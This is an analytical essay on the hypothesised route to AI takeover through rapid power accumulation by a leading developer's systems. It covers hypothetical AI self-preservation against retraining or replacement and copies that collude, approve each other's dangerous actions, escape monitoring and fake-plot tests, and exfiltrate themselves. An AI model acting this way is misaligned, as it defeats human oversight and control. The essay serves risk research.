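# Rapid power accumulation by the first advanced AI systems as a route to loss of control

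## The scenario, its premises and where it came from

Rapid power accumulation is a scenario in which humans lose control of artificial intelligence to the first one or few very capable AI systems. In this scenario, a company builds AI systems that can do most of its AI research. Research speeds up as each generation of systems helps build the next, and the company pulls further ahead of its competitors. The systems have aims that nobody at the company intended, and computing power, money and influence would help them achieve those aims, as they would most others. Copies of the systems work together to acquire chips and data centres, then money and people who can act for them. By the time a government or a rival company tries to shut them down, it is too late. Some researchers think this is the most likely way for humanity to lose control of AI. Others think it is possible but less likely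 than slower or messier routes, and a few doubt that one company's systems could ever get that far ahead.

Loss of control here means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that shape important outcomes. An AI takeover is a loss of control that AI systems cause by acting to gain power over humans. A country would lose control without a takeover if it handed its power grid and banks to software it no longer understood and then could not switch the software off.

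A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, even if it is not hostile. If a developer rewards a system for passing tests, and the system ends up aiming to pass the tests rather than to write working code, it is misaligned, though probably harmless while it is weak. "Compute" means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on explosions driven by software improvements alone (better algorithms, data and training methods), because a company can use improved software for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually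 requires years of manufacturing and construction.

A lead is the gap between the most advanced developer or system and the next. It can be measured in months or as a ratio of capabilities. The same six-month lead is a small ratio when progress is slow and a very large one when it is fast. A lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world is a decisive strategic advantage. The holder could be a country or a company as well as an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes and applies to states. According to that essay, advocates of racing for AI usually avoid the term; Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*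 notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a dominant power may have to be safe from attack now and later.

### The argument in six premises

1. AI takes over most AI research at one developer, or at a few, and speeds it up.
2. The speed-up widens the lead of those developers over everyone else.
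3. The leading systems are misaligned, and they have aims that more resources would serve.
4. Copies of these systems act together instead of checking one another.
5. The systems gain effective control of large resources, compute first, before anyone stops them.
6. Those resources suffice against everyone else, including states and other AI systems.

The sensible way to estimate the scenario's probability is to judge each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiply. Giving each of the six premises 80% yields about 26% for the whole scenario, and 90% yields 53%, so arguments with many steps deserve some suspicion. Still, the premises are far from independent (a research speed-up large enough to satisfy premise 1 makes a widening lead more plausible), and some can be bypassed. For example, systems from three different developers might collude, in which case no single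 developer would need a wide lead. The six premises describe the simplest version of one path, and the outcome could still be bad if one of them narrowly failed to hold.

Several of the premises are stronger than they may first appear. Premise 2 needs its own support because faster research does not by itself widen a lead. Developers may all automate their research within a few months of each other and accelerate together. Premise 3 requires a particular kind of misalignment. A system might have an unintended aim that lapses when its task ends, which would give it little reason to acquire a data centre.

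Premise 5 is about effective control rather than ownership. AI systems that do a company's research already run on the company's compute, because the company wants them to. They would control that compute once they decided what the chips ran, whatever the staff believed. Compute comes first because AI systems can use it directly to run more copies and do more research, while using money and influence requires human intermediaries at some stage.

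People may take the premise about copies for granted more often than any other. A developer has good reason to have some copies of a model monitor the others, and the scenario fails if the monitoring works. Bostrom gives a reason to expect the copies to act together. If sixty people out of a hundred could seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each plotter might be shut out later, and so has a motive to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified agent has no such worry. This seems right for a unified agent, but applying it to many copies of one model assumes that they amount to such an agent, which is premise 4 itself, so the argument cannot establish that premise.

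"One or few systems" should be read as few models from few developers, though there could be millions of copies. A model is one set of learned parameters, and a developer can run as many copies of it as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A system can also include its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later models, and the argument counts a line of models that passes on its aims in this way as one contender for power. If the copies do not share aims or cannot coordinate, they should be counted as many separate agents instead.

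### The comparative claim and the rival paths

The comparative claim, that rapid power accumulation is more likely than any other route to loss of control, could be false even if all six premises are plausible. If the six together have a 10% probability and some slower route has 20%, rapid power accumulation is still well worth worrying about, but it isn't the most likely route. The comparative claim could also be true at low probabilities, such as 3% against 1% for each alternative. Whether it is true depends partly on how finely the alternatives are divided. If rapid power accumulation has a 10% probability and three separate alternatives have 8% each, it is the most likely single route, but if humans did lose control, it would more likely happen some other way.

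The closest alternative scenario is broad deployment, in which many companies, armies and ministries hand work to AI systems from many developers, nobody gets far ahead, and the systems come to run much of the economy before anything goes badly wrong. Humans then lose control because many systems stop serving them at around the same time, either because the systems share a fault or because they see an opportunity and cooperate.

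In gradual disempowerment, people lose control without any AI system attempting a takeover. Each firm or government gains by delegating a decision to AI, but each delegation makes human judgement and labour matter a little less, until people no longer have the leverage or understanding to take the decisions back. This scenario does not depend on premises 3 to 6, under which AI systems are misaligned, coordinate, gather resources and prevail.

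The third rival is a power grab by humans using AI. A head of state, a general or a company's leadership uses capable and obedient systems to do what once required the cooperation of thousands of people who might have refused. Chan and colleagues describe how secret or privileged access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions, and how automating state functions could reduce the human support that a seizure of power needs. Whether this counts as loss of control in the strict sense is debatable, since a few humans would still be in charge, at least for a while. It belongs on the list because automated research, a widening lead and enough resources to prevail against everyone else would help a human usurper as much as a misaligned AI. Evidence for those premises therefore does little to distinguish the two paths. They differ in whether the systems are misaligned and whether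 they act together on aims of their own.

### Where the argument came from

The research feedback loop is the oldest part of the scenario. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell humans how to keep it under control. But Good also opened the article with the view that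 human survival depended on building such a machine early.

A chain of ever better machines does not have to lead to an explosion, because progress can still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. It also does not follow from the argument that one developer's machines would outrun everyone else's. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, disagreed at length about whether this would happen in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a later live debate.

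Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to take a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take for a venture capitalist to believe this plan. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

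Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had never closed, because better software did not give his team better brains. Throughout history, human inventions have left the brain that does the inventing unchanged, but an AI that could rewrite its own design would improve the thing that makes the improvements. This is a real difference from UberTool, and it shows that past tool-makers are an imperfect guide. It does not show how strong the new loop would be. Hanson pressed that point to the end, arguing that two quantities that speed each other up will grow without limit in any model that leaves out everything that holds them back.

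The two also argued about how fast an AI would grow. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that a single AI could grow within about a week from insignificance to a size at which it could take over the world. Hanson put this growth in capability at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He expected some years of work before the critical point, and held that a two-year growth spurt would support the argument just as well. Hanson replied that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy difficult but "hardly unheard-of". This exchange is a small version of the dispute over premise 5, on whether anyone stops the systems in time. It suggests that the answer depends as much on how much outsiders can see inside the company as on how fast the AI grows.

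Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on what determines how unequal a technological race becomes. According to Hanson, competitors stay level when information leaks, when they share standards and when they depend on one another's products. They spread out when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when prizes help the winner win again. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, above all the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. In these terms, their disagreement is largely about measurable quantities.

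By their live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their disagreement to how likely the scenario was. Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right and called the scenario "a small chance that's worth looking into", but objected to people who treated it as the main and most likely course of events. So this early critic was disputing something very like the comparative claim.

Both pictures are partly out of date. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights, "a brain in a box in a basement". Chan and colleagues estimate that the companies now trying to automate AI research are spending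 a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. This spending counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team, but it doesn't clearly support Hanson's side, since a system inside such a company starts out with vast resources close at hand.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, and on how far ahead the leading project is at the start. If the transition takes days or weeks, almost any lead is enough, because the first project finishes before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time. To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb and the first human spaceflight, and found that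 the leader was between one and sixty months ahead of the next country.

When the passage to superintelligence is of medium length, the shape of the progress curve also affects how far the leading project can pull ahead. Suppose the passage takes a year and the leader enters it six months before the follower, so the two projects overlap. Progress is slow for the first nine months, up to a crossover point beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and the last three months cover the remaining distance. The leader then has a superintelligence at month twelve, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen, even though the lead is still six months.

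Bostrom saw forces that work against a leader, mainly imitation and the power of states to tax, break up or seize a company. The counterarguments are that a follower can fall too far behind to use what it copies, and that the parts of an AI system, unlike employees, need not have private interests that tempt them to sell secrets. Bostrom also thought an AI would be more likely than a human organisation to use its advantage, because humans seldom stake everything on one gamble, and they worry about bloodshed and about their fellow conspirators. An artificial agent might have none of these inhibitions, but that depends on its aims, and therefore on premise 3.

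Christiano soon raised an objection in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the chapter. If a project with a budget of a billion dollars became ten thousand times more productive, it would still command only a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars, or about an eighth of the total at the time). Christiano thought a state was more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to get away with plundering the world. The exception was an abrupt revaluation, in which AI research suddenly became the most important resource and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant replied that world domination does not require half the world's output, since control over a well-chosen fraction, such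 as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Both points still hold, but the starting figure is out of date. Leading AI companies now command far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a correspondingly smaller increase.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano was right about the pace. Christiano had described the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that during the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months, and technology projects quite often have leads of that size. Because the project could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries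 secret, it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage in the world Christiano described at 30% or more.

Christiano objected that a project which refuses to trade with the rest of the economy will grow more slowly than those that trade, because it needs chips, energy and capital from outside. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later described a flaw that none of the critics had spotted. The argument conflated a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret discoveries is three years ahead of a world that makes 100 a year, but if the world speeds up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 discoveries give a lead of less than four months. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's hoard grows as fast as the pace of discovery does, and the lead in time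 stays constant. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through the whole acceleration would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

This seriously weakens premise 2 wherever progress is widely shared, but the premise could still hold if one actor does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage. The obvious way for a company to reach such a share is through AI systems that automate research there and, for a time, nowhere else.

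The *Review* also brings out a disagreement about premise 6 that the dispute over speed had obscured. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo had pictured a corporation, already controlled by AIs it had built or bought, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhanded tactics rather than war. On this view, the resources that matter are those that give influence over an existing power, and comparing budgets or armies misses much of the danger.

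Kokotajlo ended the review by saying that the most plausible route to disaster was a different scenario, "maybe a version" of one Christiano had described, in which automated systems across society fail together or, as Kokotajlo read it, revolt together. This scenario is much closer to the broad-deployment path than to one with a single front-runner. Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research puts one company's systems ahead.

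## Theoretical arguments that capable AI systems would gather resources

Premise 3 claims both that the leading systems have aims nobody intended and that more resources would serve those aims. Most theoretical work has addressed the second claim. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that sufficiently capable systems with goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. Bostrom generalized this in 2012 as instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

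A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to raise a company's share price have little in common, but both could do more with extra compute and buy help with money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off halfway. They therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if they don't love power or fear death. Retraining could also stop a system from achieving its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of a system that aims to maximise the number of paperclips. If its developer turned it into a system that minimised them, there would be fewer paperclips, so the original system has a reason to prevent the change.

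### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The list of rewards, called a reward function, stands for the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much total reward as possible, where later rewards count for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then

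$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent starting at *s* can collect if it acts optimally for reward function *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent can't change it. It then averages over many reward functions and rescales the total to a reward per step. So a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at a wide range of goals.

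Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. The first door leads to a single outcome, where the agent will stay forever. The second leads to three outcomes, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. The rewards for the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first door is worth 1/2 on average and the second is worth 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three uniform draws, so the second door gives the agent more power. It is also the better choice for most goals. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second door is better for three quarters of reward functions. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the figure would be 99%.

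This doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest reward behind the second door. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counts like this. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, the action that keeps more options open is best in at least as many of these assignments as the alternative. Shutdown is an extreme case of the door with one outcome. If an agent plays by the rules of Pac-Man but with arbitrary rewards, staying alive is better under most reward functions, because "game over" is one state and a living player can still reach thousands of others.

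Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They add that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. Their theorems also assume optimal behaviour, which even superhuman trained systems rarely achieve in complicated environments.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows a more modest result that bears directly on resources: gaining options without giving anything up cannot lower the best value an agent can attain. Suppose a system has two plans, worth 0.3 and 0.6 to it, and extra compute adds a third worth 0.9. The best attainable value rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the new plan is worth only 0.2, the system can ignore it and still get 0.6.

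The proof assumes that the old plans remain available and keep their value. Real acquisitions often violate this assumption, because buying chips uses up money, and stealing them takes time and may provoke a response. A trained system might also overlook the better plan or carry it out badly. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, a learned system won't necessarily act on an incentive that exists in an idealised model.

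### From useful resources to dangerous behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this gap is much wider than proponents of the power-seeking argument suppose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more achievable.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
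- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI systems would take over therefore needs something like what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue generally useful things, such as resources, far enough to disempower humanity. He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues mainly support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

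Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements at all, because an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do under rearrangements of them. In the two-door example, a designer who wants the agent to take the first door can put the highest reward there, and the 18 assignments that favour the other door then make no difference. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a similar moral case, in which someone meets an old lady and can help, mug, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values rank another option above helping, but nobody would conclude that a moderately decent person is likely to mug, insult or murder her.

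The counts also depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent does best by entering it under most reward functions. If real agents would behave that way, developers have an easy safety measure. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

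This seems like a good objection to deriving predictions directly from the theorems. It weakens the informal argument less, because compute and money are useful regardless of how anyone counts states.

Defenders can reply that counting possible goals is a reasonable way to represent ignorance. If developers can't tell what goals their training has produced, it is useful to know what an AI would do under most possible goals. Tarsney develops this reply without the reward-based model, using an agent that has randomly generated preferences over final outcomes and chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of bringing about whichever of three outcomes it picks, and a new resource would raise that chance to 70%. Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any preferences would choose to have the resource, and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.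 Money, energy and compute roughly fit this description, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so there is often no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is true but may have limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the theory is more informative about a system that could rapidly accumulate power than about one of many systems with similar strength.

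Another reply is to consider only the goals that training could plausibly have produced. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, Krakovna and Kramár argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers the objection that the theorems ignore designers, since training rules out many goals. But it still matters how likely training is to produce each remaining goal.

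Much of the disagreement depends on how well developers can control what their systems aim at. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but it could be harmless, as in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The power-seeking argument applies only to systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care about something else so much that it outweighs the harm. Thorstad thinks known failures fall well short of this. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests, but it was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

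The refusal is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean by their instructions. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it worked autonomously for months, because a system can know that an action is wrong and still give that knowledge little weight in its aims. A misaligned system that was hiding its aims would also refuse. The theorems can't settle how an autonomous system would behave either. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise for reward. That weakens predictions drawn from optimal policies, but it also means that a well-specified reward doesn't guarantee good aims.

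### Seizing power or cooperating

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote one of the standard statements of the power-seeking argument, now agrees with part of the criticism. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he says that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague. He argues that a system's reason to seek power has to outweigh everything else the system cares about, so showing that some part of its aims gives it such a reason isn't enough.

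Whether an AI system would choose to seize power becomes a question only if several conditions hold. The system's behaviour must result from planning, it must carry out its plans coherently, and seizing power must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into a data centre, even if the extra compute would help. Carlsmith expects ordinary development to produce systems that come close to meeting these conditions, since companies want AI that can run a week-long project or manage a business. The time horizon is the least certain condition, because many useful tasks are short and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future.

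If the conditions hold, the system in effect compares its best plan for seizing power with its best plan that leaves humans in charge. Carlsmith compares this to the choice of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If she tries, she has a 50% chance of getting $10 million and living on the run. Otherwise she fails or the police catch her. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and wants to avoid failure.

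In symbols, let *p* be the probability of success, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of failure and *C* the value of cooperating. An attempt is worthwhile for the system when

$$pS+(1-p)F>C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, the threshold for *p* equals the value of cooperating. A system that values cooperation at 0.3 would try if its chance of success were above 30%, while one that values it at 0.8 would need a chance above 80%. If both thought they had a 50% chance, only the first would try, even if they were equally capable.

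The other factors can change the threshold a lot:

| | Cooperation worth 0.3 | Cooperation worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success worth 1, failure worth 0 | 30% | 80% |
| Success worth 1, failure worth −1 | 65% | 90% |
| Success worth 0.5, failure worth 0 | 60% | never worthwhile |

The last row could describe a system that dislikes what it would have to do to gain power, which halves the value of success. If the system is already fairly content, a moderate dislike of this kind rules out an attempt, whatever its chance of success. Developers therefore don't need to give a system perfect aims to prevent an attempt, because they can combine imperfect aims with security measures that keep *p* low.

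The relevant *p* is the system's own estimate, which *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes is at least decently calibrated. An overconfident system would make attempts that a more careful one would reject, and would fail more often.

Deciding whether to take over is much simpler for a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith points out that if a system can take over very easily and in many ways, it hardly needs to consider failure. Its dislike of particular methods also matters less, because it can look for one it doesn't mind. To choose takeover, it then only has to prefer having power to the best alternative, and a weak form of instrumental convergence would be enough to produce that preference.

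This is a partial answer to Thorstad's bank robber. Someone who objects to stealing might accept the same money if it came by an unobjectionable route, and a very capable system would have many routes to choose from. But if the system objects to the result itself, namely that humans lose control, then no change of route removes the objection. So for an overwhelmingly strong system, a great deal depends on whether training produced an aversion to that particular result. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast, but far from obvious, since somewhat weaker AI systems would already be guarding against it. (The true size of *p* is a military and political question that the calculation takes as given.)

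The value of cooperating may be especially low for early systems. In an intelligence explosion, a misaligned system could expect its developer to retrain or replace it within months. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.8 if the system keeps its aims and its position, but only 0.1 if the developer changes its aims or replaces it with a system that has different ones. If the system thinks the second case is 70% likely, cooperating is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The threshold for an attempt then falls from 80% to 31%. A competitor about to build a stronger system with different aims also lowers the value of cooperating, because the first system would soon lose its influence.

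The threat of replacement also affects when a system would act. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance of success now and 60% in a year, and expects nothing of value if its developer replaces it in the meantime. Waiting is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of still running with the same aims in a year. A system facing little risk of replacement could wait until success was nearly certain, but one that expects replacement soon may have to act while it is still fairly weak, and may well fail and alert everyone else.

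This does not mean that early attempts are likely. If the threshold for trying is a 31% chance of success, a system with a 5% chance has no reason to try. Replacement is also a much smaller loss if the successor shares the system's aims, so a system that can influence the training of later models has a reason to keep working quietly. Developers could also raise the value of cooperating, for example by promising to preserve old models or to give them some of what they aim for, provided the system believed the promise.

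A system can also gather resources in smaller steps than an attempt to take over the world. It might tamper with its own training to keep its aims the same, or copy itself to a server outside the company. The same comparison applies to each step, but the chance of success may be higher and the system may lose less if it fails. Success at one step can raise *p* for the next. A series of such steps gives premise 5 a more plausible theoretical basis than a single all-or-nothing attempt would, though each step gives people another chance to notice.

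### Why not trade instead?

Perhaps the most natural objection is that trade and law usually serve an agent better than conquest. Companies rarely get their resources by force, even when much richer than their neighbours. Trade benefits both sides, courts protect what each side earns, and fighting destroys wealth and invites retaliation. A highly capable AI system would have plenty to sell, and could earn compute instead of stealing it. Christiano's point that a project which refuses to trade will grow more slowly also applies to a rogue system. Thorstad reports a more theoretical version of the objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

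The objection is that cooperation is worth a lot and failure is very bad. This seems right for a system roughly matched with those around it, but is much less convincing for one that is far ahead of them. Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from exchange than from taking what the weaker side has. If a system gets goods worth 10 by leaving a power station in human hands, but could get 50 by running the station for its own purposes, the gains from trade don't protect the station's owners.

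A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares makes a similar comparison explicit. It divides the universe into regions between which an agent can move resources. Suppose the best and worst states of one region differ in value to the agent by at most *c*. If the agent can gain more than *c* elsewhere by using that region's resources, its optimal strategies will interfere with the region. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much weight the agent gives the human region, and could be expected to make it large. The agent would then move resources towards humans. This is a fair criticism of the model as a forecast, but it means that humans in the model depend on the system's aims for their safety, and no longer on its need to trade with them.

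Property law is similarly of limited value to a system that its owner may lawfully retrain or delete. Governments could make cooperation more attractive to AI systems by giving them some legal protection. But this would also let misaligned systems accumulate resources legally, and trade is one way a system could become strong enough to no longer need trade. So the objection counts strongly against an early attempt, but less against a later one by a system that is already far stronger than everyone else. It is strongest when many AI systems have similar strength and can punish one another for breaking the rules, as long as they don't join forces against humans.

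### Whether copies would act together

Premise 4 is about AI systems working together inside one company. Carlsmith suggests counting each running copy of a model as a separate AI, which has the advantage of requiring an explanation for any coordination between copies.

The simplest reason copies of an AI system might cooperate is that they share the same aims. Copies have the same parameters, so if one has a misaligned long-term aim, the others probably do too. If the aim is an outcome in the world, such as having as many theorems proved as possible, it makes no difference which copy achieves it, and the copies have nothing to bargain over. They may not even need to communicate, because each copy can predict what another would do in a given position by considering what it would do there itself. A copy whose job is to monitor another could recognise a dangerous action and approve it anyway.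 Copies with different aims might still make a deal that each expects to benefit from.

How much this matters depends on how closely the copies' choices are correlated. Suppose a plan fails if any one of 1,000 copies reports it, and each copy is 99% likely to stay silent. If the copies decide independently, the chance that none reports it is about 0.004%. If they all decide alike, the chance is 99%. Real copies would fall between these extremes.

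Copies with the same training could still have different aims. Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself in particular, just as clones of a ruthless egoist would be rivals. A copy that aims to keep itself running has little reason to risk deletion for another. Copies also work on different tasks under different instructions, and those that run for a long time may build up different memories. If their aims depend heavily on these differences, a thousand copies could have hundreds of different aims.

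Whether copies would act together therefore depends on the kind of misalignment in premise 3. Long-term aims about the state of the world give copies reason both to gather resources and to cooperate. Selfish aims could make resources just as valuable to them but set them against each other, so premise 4 is considerably more likely if premise 3 holds because the systems have long-term aims about the world.

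Developers can try to make coordination harder by watching the messages between copies or having a different model do the monitoring. Carlsmith thinks that when one company's model becomes misaligned, a model from a company with notably different training methods is more likely to remain aligned, though some correlation probably remains even between companies, and more between successive models from the same company. Experiments can measure how often current agents cover for each other, but future copies may have stronger reasons to do so and be better at hiding it.

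A developer could also send copies fake invitations to join a plot. If one in ten of a copy's potential partners is a test, a copy that approaches ten of them has about a 35% chance of avoiding all the tests. Such tests work against copies that have to recruit each other, but much less well against copies that coordinate without invitations, by each acting on the same prediction of what the others will do.

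## Growth models of whether the first developer's lead widens

A system with good reasons to seize power can do little to act on them if its rivals are just as strong. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether one developer's systems would get far ahead of the rest. Economists have long studied how research effort turns into technological progress, and several have recently applied their models to AI. The models help identify which quantities matter, but the data on most of them are poor.

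### The software growth equation

Let *S* be the level of a developer's AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work its algorithms get out of a given amount of compute, and let *R* be its research effort. In the standard model, the proportional growth rate of *S* is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

where $\dot S$ is the speed at which *S* changes and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *S* halves the pace that a team of fixed size can manage.

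Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. AI researchers run on the software they are improving. Suppose AI does all the research and the developer's compute stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}\propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

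Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling the software doubles the workforce, which would double the pace of progress, but harder problems reduce that doubled pace by 29%. Progress therefore ends up 41% faster than before. If β is 1.5 instead, progress ends up 29% slower than before.

Tom Davidson and co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have contributed most to the case that *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, rely on estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals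 are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the usual version of the model, λ is at most 1 (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, progress would become ten times faster after nearly two years.

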